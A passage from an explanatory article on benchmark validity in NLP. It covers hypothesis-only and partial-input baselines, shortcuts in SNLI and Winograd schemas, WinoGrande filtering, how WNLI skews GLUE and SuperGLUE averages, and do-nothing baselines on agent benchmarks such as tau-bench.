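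A developer whose model only matches the majority-class guess can check whether the format is the problem without waiting for a better model. The quickest way is to put the items in the form the model saw during pretraining and score the possible answers before any fine-tuning, as Kocijan and colleagues did. If the model beats random choice, it has some relevant ability that the original format may be hiding. If it doesn't, the developer should still try fine-tuning in more than one format, with the same examples and number of attempts for each.

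## Checking whether the test can be passed without the skill

WNLI gave no credit to models that could resolve some pronouns. A benchmark can also fail in the opposite way, by giving high scores to systems that lack the skill. A constant guess reveals this only if one answer is much more common than the others, or if the metric rewards constant answers, as SuperGLUE's gender-parity score does. On a test with three equally common answers, a constant guess scores 33% even if a careless reader could guess most answers correctly.

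A partial-input baseline catches more shortcuts than the constant guess does. The developer removes from every item something a person would need to answer it, trains a model on what is left, and tests it on items cut in the same way. If the model does much better than the constant guess, the remaining text gives away some of the answers.

### Judging entailment without the premise

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, has 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers were shown a photo caption (the premise) and asked to write three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption (labeled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral"), and one definitely false ("contradiction").

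Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the source of GLUE's MNLI task, it got 53.9%, against 35.4%. If the classifier guessed at random whenever it had no useful cue, cues would determine its answer on about half of SNLI's items and 30% of MultiNLI's.

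In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check with a neural network on ten datasets, and the network beat the constant guess on six. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Constant guess | Hypothesis only | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SPR (properties of people and things in an event) | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
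| SciTail (school science) | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| SICK (rewritten captions) | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR (pronouns) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SPR, the model given only the hypothesis beat every published system that was also given the premise. It had learned, for example, that "Experts were sentient" is usually true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues accept that this is knowledge about the world, and that using it is not strictly wrong as part of understanding language. But because a model can score well this way, a high SPR score is poor evidence that a system has compared the two sentences.

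The cue in FN+ is harder to defend. Its creators replaced words with automatically chosen paraphrases, and poor paraphrases often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the road the system works". In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. A model could therefore get some of the answers right by checking only the grammar of the hypothesis.

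The last row covers Rahman and Ng's pronoun problems, recast as inference in much the same way as WNLI. The hypothesis repeats the whole sentence with a noun in place of the pronoun ("People raise dogs because dogs are obedient"), so a model that sees only the hypothesis still has everything it needs to answer. The model tested this way tied with the constant guess because it gave every item the same label, and systems with both sentences did no better. Like BERT's failures on WNLI, this result is evidence about the model's learning, not about whether the dataset has shortcuts.

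### How writers' habits give answers away

The cues in SNLI come mostly from how crowdworkers wrote hypotheses on request. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men, one worker wrote a true hypothesis saying there were "at least three people", a possible one saying the woman was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and a false one saying she was not taking any money. The quick way to write something certainly true is to be vaguer than the caption, so "dog" becomes "animal" and an exact number becomes "some". Adding an invented purpose makes a sentence merely possible, and adding a negative makes it false.

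Another easy way to contradict a photo of someone doing something is to say that the person is asleep. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, "sleeping" appears 108 times, and 88% of those hypotheses are contradictions. "Nobody" appears 52 times, always in a contradiction. Length is also a cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

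Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these habits. The example given to crowdworkers began with two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis described them as "animals outdoors", and the possible one had them running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly tied to entailment in the dataset.

A model picks up such cues by ordinary training. For each word w and label l, the training data contain a proportion

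p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

A model that starts by giving each label a third of the probability can lower its loss on a hypothesis containing "sleeping" by moving towards 88% for contradiction, without using the premise. The same patterns appear in the test set, so this also raises test accuracy, and the score alone doesn't show whether the gain came from better reasoning. Proofreading the items wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one is a good example with the right label. It only appears when someone counts words across thousands of items.

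The check is still needed when language models write the test items instead of crowdworkers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from three datasets written by language models, and these classifiers could also predict many labels. They did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns that differ somewhat from those in crowdworkers' writing.

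### Whether models rely on the cues

A test may contain a shortcut that some models don't use. Gururangan and colleagues tried to measure how much models relied on shortcuts by dividing the test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three systems they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the cues.

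The gap only partly supports that conclusion. The hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard items by definition, and random guessing would score about 33%. A model that scores 72.7% on them must be using the premise a good deal. Some items may also be hard for reasons unrelated to cues, such as a doubtful label.

A more direct test changes the premise and leaves the cue in place. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited 300 SNLI premises to change the correct label. In one item, a girl rides her ox in a lush green field in the premise and in a desert in the hypothesis. Changing the premise's setting to the Sahara turns the contradiction into an entailment. They chose items that a model could answer from the hypothesis alone or from a bag of words, so a model relying on those cues should still give the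 old answer.

RoBERTa, trained on SNLI with all its cues, got about 73% of the edited items right, while a bag-of-words model got 16%. So training on a flawed dataset hadn't stopped RoBERTa from learning to use the premise. But accuracy varied with the type of edit and was only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment, so the title's "they don't" is too strong.

Researchers are still working on both parts of the problem in 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight during training to examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. "Not", "nobody" and "never" are still the clearest signs of contradiction in SNLI. Without the reweighting, accuracy on SNLI falls by only 0.2 points, but the usual test set is a poor place to look for the benefit because relying on cues helps models score well there.

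*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a form of premise editing to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a suspected cue to another place in the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

### Word associations in Winograd schemas

Winograd twins block shortcuts only if neither noun has a special link to the changed word. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) asked people to look for such links in WSC273 and found them in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.5%). In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a reader can tell what "it" refers to with little help from the rest of the sentence.

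The best system tested, a version of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), got 91.9% of these 37 sentences right and 65.7% of the others, for an overall score of 69.2%. The flawed sentences therefore raised its score by only 3.5 points. They helped weaker systems more in relative terms. Excluding them lowered the score of an ensemble of ten earlier language models from 61.5% to 56.8%, removing about 40% of its lead over chance.

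Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in the 131 sentences that still made sense afterward. For example, "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" becomes "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma", and the right answer switches from one name to the other. GPT-2's accuracy on these sentences fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap. It switched its answer only 63% of the time, while a perfect system would always switch and random guessing would switch half the time. Part of GPT-2's score therefore came from a bias toward one name or noun, regardless of what the sentence said.

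### Removing the candidates or half the sentence

People can miss subtle associations, so Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a trained model to look for them in *Back to Square One*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun problems, and tested it on sentences with parts removed. One version deletes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large".

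Each cell in the table gives the share of sentences the model got right, followed by the share of twin pairs in which it got both right.

| What the model sees | WSC273 | WSC273 without the 37 flawed sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% / 79.4% | 89.5% / 79.1% | 71.5% / 58.5% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 60.7% / 40.4% | 58.1% / 34.4% | 53.1% / 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% / 33.9% | 59.9% / 25.0% | 53.1% / 22.3% |
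| Random guessing | 50% / 25% | 50% / 25% | 50% / 25% |

The scores of 60.7% and 64.9% on WSC273 are more than three standard errors above chance, even though experts wrote these schemas specifically to prevent shortcuts. But giving the model the whole sentence raises the better score by about 25 points, so such shortcuts explain well under half of its lead over chance.

People could probably still answer some of the damaged sentences when only the candidates are missing, though Elazar and colleagues expected otherwise. If something "doesn't fit into" something else because it is too large, and the choice is between a trophy and a suitcase, most people would use common sense about containers and say the trophy. The half-sentence version is the better check, since both trophies and suitcases can be too large.

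The trophy sentence also shows a different kind of leak. RoBERTa got both twins right in both damaged versions, although the human reviewers had found no word association. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the example, which would mean this schema is no longer "Google-proof". The example is popular in articles about AI, and they found two websites that quote it in a web crawl of the kind used for RoBERTa's pretraining.

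The amount of leakage this check finds also depends on how the model learned the task. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment using RoBERTa's pretrained output layer, the model did equally well on whole sentences, but the share of pairs it got right with half-sentences from WSC273 fell from 33.9% to 22.3%.

### Scoring twins together

Elazar and colleagues recommend giving credit only when a model gets both sentences in a twin pair right. A model that resolves one twin by a lucky association usually gets the other wrong, so it gets no credit for the pair. Random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

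RoBERTa's score on WSC273 drops from 89.7% to 79.4% when it gets credit only for pairs in which it answers both twins correctly. Most of that drop would occur even if its errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 89.7% of the time would then get both twins right in 0.897², or 80.5%, of the pairs. The drop therefore doesn't show that ten points of the original score were undeserved, and people would lose points under this rule too.

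The pattern of errors is more informative than the drop. Of the 136 pairs, RoBERTa got both twins right in 108 and exactly one right in 28, and it never got both wrong. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same noun both times. So in about a fifth of the pairs, the word that should have changed the answer did not change the model's choice.

The same breakdown weakens one of Elazar and colleagues' conclusions. They also tested models without fine-tuning, by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair. In the trophy example, the model had to choose between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, the best model, a relative of BERT called ALBERT, got 58.7% of the sentences right but only 20.8% of the pairs. Since 20.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, they describe the models as performing randomly.

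The two percentages fit 144 pairs, with both answers right in 30, one right in 109, and neither right in 5. A model whose choice of word had nothing to do with the noun would get both answers wrong as often as both right, so a split of 30 to 5 is very unlikely by chance. ALBERT seems to have strongly preferred one word in most pairs, much as the prompted models overuse one label, and this preference hid a modest ability to tell the nouns apart. On WSC273 without the flawed sentences, it got 54.8% of the pairs right, more than twice the chance score.

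Twin scoring therefore needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. It also can't cover every WNLI item, because, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* points out, some of the sentences have no twin with a changed word. A developer who suspects that a high WNLI score comes from associations would have to write the missing twins or use the half-sentence check.

### Filtering out the easy items in WinoGrande

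A benchmark's creators can remove items with shortcuts before release if a simple program can find them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried this on a large scale in *WinoGrande*. Crowdworkers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences, each built around a word from a randomly assigned how-to article to keep the topics varied. Three other workers checked every sentence and rejected any that were ambiguous or that a reader could answer from the words around the pronoun, which left 53,000 sentences.

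Sakaguchi and colleagues then used a filtering program called AfLite to look for subtler patterns. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector. AfLite trains 64 simple linear classifiers on these vectors, each on a different random sample of 10,000, and has each classifier predict the answers to the rest. It ranks the sentences by the share of predictions that were correct and removes up to 500 of the highest-ranked, provided that share is at least 75%. It repeats this with new classifiers until it finds fewer than 500 sentences to remove.

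One of the removed pairs says that William could climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak. The other version replaces "weak" with "strong". Across the whole dataset, when a negative word appears near the pronoun, the pronoun tends to refer to the person in the negative part of the sentence. A classifier can learn that pattern without knowing anything about climbing, even though each version looks like a fair question on its own.

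Only 12,282 items remained after filtering. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people, but it scored 50.0% when it saw only the words around the gap. In this respect the filter worked, and Elazar and colleagues got similar results with damaged sentences.

Filtering has drawbacks, however. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the 9,248 filtered training items, it stayed at chance. With 10,234 items from the full collection, it scored 74.7% on the same filtered test. The two training sets were almost the same size, so the model must have learned something from the easy items that it could use on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues had warned in 2018 that easy items such as "a dog is an animal" contain real inference, and that a model may need them to learn. They also noted that removing every contradiction with the word "no" leaves "no"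 mostly in the other two classes, which makes it a new cue.

AfLite adds one protection but removes another, because it judges each sentence separately and often drops one twin while keeping the other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* counts 56% of the filtered items as having no twin, rather than the third that Sakaguchi and colleagues reported. Items without twins seem to be easier. Elazar and colleagues' model scored 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the sentences with twins, which implies about 84% on those without.

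Some obvious cues also survived the filtering. In one remaining item, a doctor diagnoses Justin as bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the solver must choose which of them had terrible nerves. In another, square tablecloths won't cover round tables because one of the two is square, and the solver must choose which, although the sentence has already called the tablecloths square. By March 2021, a fine-tuned version of T5 led WinoGrande's leaderboard with about 91%. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), which translates the test, also describes the English original as less challenging for large language models than researchers had expected.

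### When a partial-input baseline finds nothing

A partial-input model that scores at chance has failed to find one kind of pattern in one part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show how little this can prove. They added a code letter to every premise (A, C or E) and to every hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the two letters together determine the label:

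| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every letter appears with all three labels equally often, so neither the premise's letter nor the hypothesis's letter predicts the label on its own. A model given both letters can label every example correctly by memorising nine combinations, without understanding the text.

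Something similar happens in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that the first model got wrong. For example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" looks like an entailment by itself, but looks like a contradiction when the added word is "camera", because children near a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling at it. A hypothesis-only check can't find this cue even though a full model can use it.

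Better models also find cues that earlier ones missed. The creators of SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible next event from four endings, filtered its endings against a set of simpler classifiers. Trichelair and colleagues then gave BERT the endings without the scene that they were supposed to continue. It scored 70.0%, against 80.9% with the scene and 25% for random guessing. (The same weakness persists in newer multiple-choice tests: *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a small language model that reached 83% on a version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.)

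The partial-input model also has to learn from the dataset before its failure means much. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that the F1 scores of two 27-billion-parameter models fell from as high as 87.5 to between 21 and 29 when the premise was removed. That is below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But always choosing the same label, when three are equally common, gives a macro-F1 of 16.7, so scores in the twenties could come from models that mostly answered "neutral", a sensible reply when there is no premise. If the models were only prompted, not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, they had little chance to learn its writers' habits. A small classifier trained on the hypotheses alone would be a stricter test of the dataset.

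Developers should also check each part of the input in turn. For fact-checking datasets, researchers have mostly tried to predict the verdict from the claim alone. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) instead examines whether the way creators assemble evidence for claims labelled "not enough information" reveals that label.

### The verdict on the Winograd challenge

Davis, Morgenstern and Levesque proposed the Winograd challenge as a test that would be easy for people, simple to mark, and a measure of common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues review its history and judge that it met the first two aims but failed the third.

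Their argument is mainly about the choice of task, whose limits would remain even if every schema were flawless. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. Language models learned to resolve them from huge amounts of text, but at the time still made elementary mistakes about everyday situations elsewhere. The schemas also cover few kinds of knowledge. For example, only one involves reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs.

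Several researchers had predicted this. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the general problem of understanding. Davis and colleagues now doubt that any test made of many small items of one type can measure common sense. They suggest setting longer tasks with free-form answers or questioning a system interactively, though they accept that both are much harder to mark.

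Current models make fewer of the everyday mistakes discussed in the 2022 paper, so that part of its argument is weaker now, but its point about narrowness has newer support. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares prompted language models of up to 70 billion parameters with systems trained specifically to link pronouns to nouns in ordinary text. The specialised systems do relatively poorly on Winograd schemas, yet they resolve certain pronouns from real documents more accurately than the language models do. A developer who used Winograd scores to choose a system for real documents could therefore pick the wrong one, even if every schema were free of shortcuts.

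## Counting a task at baseline in a suite's average

GLUE's overall score is a plain average of nine task scores, so WNLI's 146 test pairs count for as much as MRPC's 1,725. Each correct WNLI answer adds 0.076 points to the average. In late July 2019 the top two systems on the leaderboard, RoBERTa (88.5) and XLNet (88.4), were 0.1 points apart, which is less than two WNLI answers add. SuperGLUE also weights its tasks equally, because Wang and colleagues knew of no fair way to choose other weights. One item in its Winograd task therefore counts for as much as 22 yes/no questions in its BoolQ task.

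When systems only tie with the constant guess on a task, a benchmark's users can count each system's real score in the average, substitute the constant guess's score, leave the task out, measure every score from its baseline, or repair the task. On GLUE, these choices moved averages by up to five points and changed which system came out ahead.

### Real scores and substituted scores

The pretraining comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how real scores from a faulty split affect a suite's average. They reported development scores for most of their networks, but in the averages they replaced any WNLI score below 56.3%, the score of a constant guess, with that figure. The right-hand column below gives their published averages, and the column before it gives the averages with the real WNLI scores.

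| Recurrent network | WNLI | Average with real score | Average after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in its main layers | 31.0 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Trained on each task alone | 11.3 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Pretrained on QNLI | 56.3 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Pretrained to predict words in Wikipedia text | 25.4 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

With real WNLI scores, the network with random weights beats the one trained on each task, and pretraining on QNLI looks better than pretraining on Wikipedia text. The reversed split causes both misleading results, so substituting the baseline score was sensible. The five-point change for the network trained on each task is also far larger than the noise between runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated three experiments with new random seeds, the average had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points.

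Substituting the baseline for scores below it can only raise a score, and it hides differences between systems below the baseline. In the earlier version of the GLUE paper, the weakest model scored 55.5% on WNLI's test set. Replacing that score with the 65.1% baseline adds 1.1 points to the model's average, although its answers are unchanged.

Mixing real and substituted scores in a table also causes confusion. Wang and colleagues' table gives the BERT model they trained first on all the GLUE tasks a WNLI test score of 34.9 and an average of 77.3. Readers can discover the mismatch only by recalculating the average, which would be 73.9 with a WNLI score of 34.9 and is 77.3 only with 65.1. The choice of score determines whether this model ranks above or below the BERT model trained first on MNLI, which has an average of 77.1.

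### Leaving WNLI out

BERT has two GLUE averages, 80.5 on the leaderboard and 82.1 in the paper by Devlin and colleagues. Omitting WNLI raises the leaderboard figure to about 82.5. The paper's average also omits WNLI, but it is slightly lower because it uses one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B (a sentence-similarity task), where the leaderboard uses two, and because it counts MNLI twice, once for each of its two test sets. It is still an average of nine numbers, so readers can't tell from its form that a task is missing.

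Comparing different kinds of averages can mislead by a point or two. BigBird's leaderboard score of 83.9 is 1.8 points above the average in the BERT paper, but 3.4 points above BERT's leaderboard score.

Devlin and colleagues said they omitted WNLI from their average to be fair to OpenAI's GPT. BERT's lead over GPT was smaller in their paper (7.0 points) than on the leaderboard (7.7 points), which fits that reason, although other differences in averaging may also have affected the gap.

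Later papers copied the practice of excluding WNLI. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020), which adds recurrent layers to BERT, excludes "the problematic WNLI set," citing the BERT paper, and counts MNLI twice in its averages. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls the exclusion standard. In its comparison of development scores, *XLNet* leaves the WNLI column blank for every system, including RoBERTa, whose developers had published a score of 91.3%.

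The reversed split justifies leaving WNLI out when a paper reports development scores, as *TRANS-BLSTM* does, but not when it reports test scores. By mid-2019 several systems had beaten the constant guess on the test set by more than 20 points, and if a paper omits the test score, readers can't tell whether its model can do the same.

Another argument for keeping a task that everyone fails is that it gives teams an incentive to work on it. In May 2019, raising BigBird's WNLI score to the human level would have added 3.4 points to its GLUE average. Closing the next largest gap, on RTE, would have added only 0.9. Within weeks, teams had found methods that worked on WNLI. They would have had less reason to try if GLUE's creators had dropped the task.

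Until then, including WNLI in the average made progress look slower than it was. According to Nangia and Bowman, the best GLUE average rose 13.9 points, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. If the best system scored 65.1 on WNLI at both dates, the average of the other eight tasks rose 15.6 points.

### When machines passed the human average

Nangia and Bowman put human performance on GLUE at 87.1. They list a score of 83.9 for BigBird, which seems to be an earlier version of Microsoft's MT-DNN, since they cite the MT-DNN paper for it. MT-DNN reached 87.6 on June 6, 2019, two weeks after the date they give for BigBird's score. Microsoft attributed the latest improvement "primarily" to a new method for WNLI. MT-DNN's WNLI score of 89.0% matches that of the hybrid model by He and colleagues, which suggests that the new method was their model.

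The table shows the averages recalculated in two ways. In the middle column, every machine gets 65.1 on WNLI, the score of the constant guess, and the human score is unchanged. The last column excludes WNLI for both machines and humans.

| | Published average | Machines held at 65.1 on WNLI | WNLI left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| BigBird, May 2019 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
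| MT-DNN, June 2019 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| RoBERTa, July 2019 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.4 |

(The WNLI scores behind the last three rows come from the leaderboard figures in *RoBERTa*. XLNet's was 90.4% in July and had reached 92.5% by late October.)

Without its WNLI gain, MT-DNN would have been more than two points below the human average in June instead of above it. Later leaders would also have fallen below the human average without high WNLI scores. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, which announces a system called MT-DNN-SMART, lists that system's average as 89.9 and a T5 entry's as 89.7. With 65.1 on WNLI, both would have averaged about 86.6, below the human average.

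The middle column isn't a fair comparison, because it credits people with 95.9% on WNLI but gives machines no credit for anything they learned on it. This lowers the machines' averages by up to 3.4 points. With WNLI left out for both, BigBird had already drawn level with people in May, scoring 86.2 to their 85.9. Most of that lead comes from a revised QNLI test set, on which the larger BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the version people took. Machines therefore drew level in May if WNLI is left out, passed people in June if it counts for both, and took longer if only people get credit for it.

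Like WNLI, the duplicate-question task QQP had a doubtful influence on the result. People averaged 70.0 over its two metrics and BigBird 81.2. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. A model can learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 training examples, but the crowdworkers saw only 20. QQP alone gave BigBird an advantage of 1.2 points in the average. Without QQP and WNLI, people led again, by 88.2 to 86.9.

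The format of QNLI also changed, with leading systems comparing several candidate sentences and choosing the best instead of judging each question and sentence separately. *RoBERTa* says this "significantly simplifies the task". RoBERTa scored 94.7% on the development set in the original format and 98.9% on the test set with ranking. If the format explained the whole difference, it would add about half a point to the GLUE average, though the test score also comes from an ensemble.

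The systems' progress on the other tasks is real, but a lead of half a point over people can't support a claim about language understanding in general when the treatment of one small task can reverse it. Wang and colleagues noted in the SuperGLUE paper that the best system beat people on only four of the nine tasks. They still used its overall lead, 88.4 to 87.1, as evidence that GLUE had too little room left to measure progress.

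### Measuring scores from the baseline

Rescaling gives the constant guess a score of zero on every task:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline).

The maximum can be 100% or the human score. On WNLI, with a baseline of 65.1 and a maximum of 100, BERT's 65.1 becomes 0% and XLNet's 90.4 becomes 72%.

SuperGLUE's results include a row for the constant guess, so we can rescale the scores for the whole suite. In the next table, we average the metrics for tasks that have two and use the human score as the maximum.

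| Task | Constant guess | BERT | People | BERT, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.3 | 77.4 | 89.0 | 57% |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 35.1 | 79.7 | 97.4 | 72% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50.0 | 70.6 | 100.0 | 41% |
| MultiRC (reading) | 30.7 | 47.0 | 66.9 | 45% |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 33.0 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 66% |
| RTE (inference) | 50.3 | 71.6 | 93.6 | 49% |
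| WiC (word senses) | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 65% |
| WSC (pronouns) | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 | −2% |
| Average | 47.1 | 69.0 | 89.8 | 49% |

A constant guess, made without reading the questions, scores 47.1 on SuperGLUE. BERT's 69.0 is 77% of the human average, but only about halfway from that guess to the human average. The tasks also rank differently when BERT is compared with people. Its raw score is higher on RTE than on WiC, but it is closer to human performance on WiC, where people score only 80%.

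Some ways of rescaling scores ignore the baseline. A chart of GLUE progress in the SuperGLUE paper sets human performance to 1.0 on each task. If that means dividing by the human score, BERT's majority-class answers on WNLI appear as 0.68, which suggests the model is two-thirds of the way to human performance. Subtracting the baseline from both scores before dividing would give 0.

Rescaling also gives more weight to tasks with high baselines. A single WNLI answer is worth 0.7 points of raw accuracy but 2.0 points after rescaling, because only 34.9 points separate the baseline from 100%. This makes chance differences on a small test look larger. Scores below the baseline become negative, so the BERT model with 34.9% on WNLI would get −87%. A benchmark could set negative scores to zero, but that is the same as substituting the constant guess and hides the same failures.

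A task's score also depends on the choice of baseline. On a scale where the baseline is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, a model with 60% accuracy on WNLI scores −15% if the baseline is always guessing the majority class and +20% if it is random guessing. For a suite with both balanced and unbalanced tasks, it seems clearer to use balanced accuracy for the unbalanced ones.

### Why SuperGLUE kept a Winograd task

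SuperGLUE's creators repaired the task by giving it a new split and a new format, and kept it and RTE as the two hardest tasks from GLUE. The remaining tasks came from an open call that drew about 30 proposals. The creators discarded unsuitable proposals, tested people and a BERT-based system on each remaining task, and removed those that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for the system.

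This procedure selects tasks with a large gap between people and machines. A large gap can mean that machines lack a skill, but a reversed split, an unhelpful format or a failed training run can also produce one. Testing people can't detect problems that affect only models. WNLI had the widest gap in GLUE, so the procedure would easily have selected it.

Besides the gap between human and model scores, Wang and colleagues had evidence that models could learn from this material, because new methods had already raised WNLI scores to 90.4%. People were still about five points ahead, and Wang and colleagues expected those last points to be hard to gain.

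Their own baseline didn't use those methods, however. Their best BERT system scored 64.3% on the Winograd task, against 100% for people, the largest gap in the suite. That gap accounts for 4.5 of the 18.3 points between the system's average and the human one. If the system had reached 90.4% on this task, the overall gap would have been 15.0 points. About a fifth of the overall gap therefore came from comparing people with a method that others had already improved on, assuming the improved methods would have worked as well in the new format.

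### A later suite that dropped the task

Some later benchmark designers have dropped the Winograd task. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a suite that tests how well models learn from 10, 20 or 30 examples, leaves it out because "the dataset is small and noisy". "Small" is a little odd as a complaint here, since WNLI's 634 training pairs are far more than CLUES uses, and four of the six CLUES tasks have only 200 to 210 test items, not many more than WNLI's 146. "Noisy" is fair if it refers to unstable scores, but the human score on WNLI is evidence against wrong labels.

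CLUES also requires a clear gap between people and machines, but that gap can depend on the format. After training on 30 film reviews, RoBERTa scored 53.2% when it picked out the answer as a span of text with a new output layer, and 90.2% when it filled in a missing word with its pretrained one. People scored 83.7%, so the same model was about 30 points behind them in one format and more than six points ahead in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues report both results and kept the task because most other models still scored below people.

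CLUES leaves out the Winograd task, but some scores in the suite still tie with a constant guess. In two CLUES tasks, a model must list all the people, organisations or places named in a sentence. Many sentences name none of the requested kind, and the metric gives full marks for a correct empty list. The smaller BERT scored 51.3 on one task and 62.8 on the other whether it trained on 10, 20 or 30 examples, with no variation between five training sets. Mukherjee and colleagues explain in a footnote that BERT often returned empty lists, and that the repeated score is the share of items for which an empty list is correct.

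After 30 examples, RoBERTa scored 44.7 and 48.4 on the same two tasks, below a program that always returns nothing. If scores are rescaled so that this program gets 0% and a perfect score is 100%, BERT gets 0% on both tasks and RoBERTa gets −14% and −39%. A reader who saw only the raw scores might conclude that RoBERTa had learned nearly as much as BERT. However, RoBERTa did output names and lost points for the wrong ones, while BERT output none. The CLUES results have no row for the constant guess, so readers have to find the footnote to notice this. SuperGLUE includes the constant guess beside the other scores, in its "Most Frequent" row, so readers can work out any of the averages above.

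## Trivial baselines for current language models and agents

Unlike SuperGLUE, most current benchmarks don't report a trivial system's score beside the models' scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Only GAIA reported anything similar (results from a search engine).

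An agent's output may be a changed database, a patched program or a page of text, so there is no most common answer to guess. Benchmark designers can still score a system that plainly lacks the skill being tested. The choice of system depends on the benchmark's grading method.

### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench (or tau-bench), from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The model under test replies, following a written policy and using tools that read and change a database. A program then compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. For some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for a required piece of text.

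Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never says or does anything also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where the published figure for an agent built on GPT-4o was 35%. An agent that prints the whole database does slightly better on the airline tasks, because its output contains whatever text the program checks for.

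Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran later models on the airline tasks with a general-purpose scaffold. A scaffold is the prompts and control code that turn a model into an agent. The last row below, taken from the leaderboard's page *TAU-bench Airline*, shows results with a different scaffold.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% |
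| Prints the whole database | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
| o4-mini High, general-purpose scaffold | 18% |
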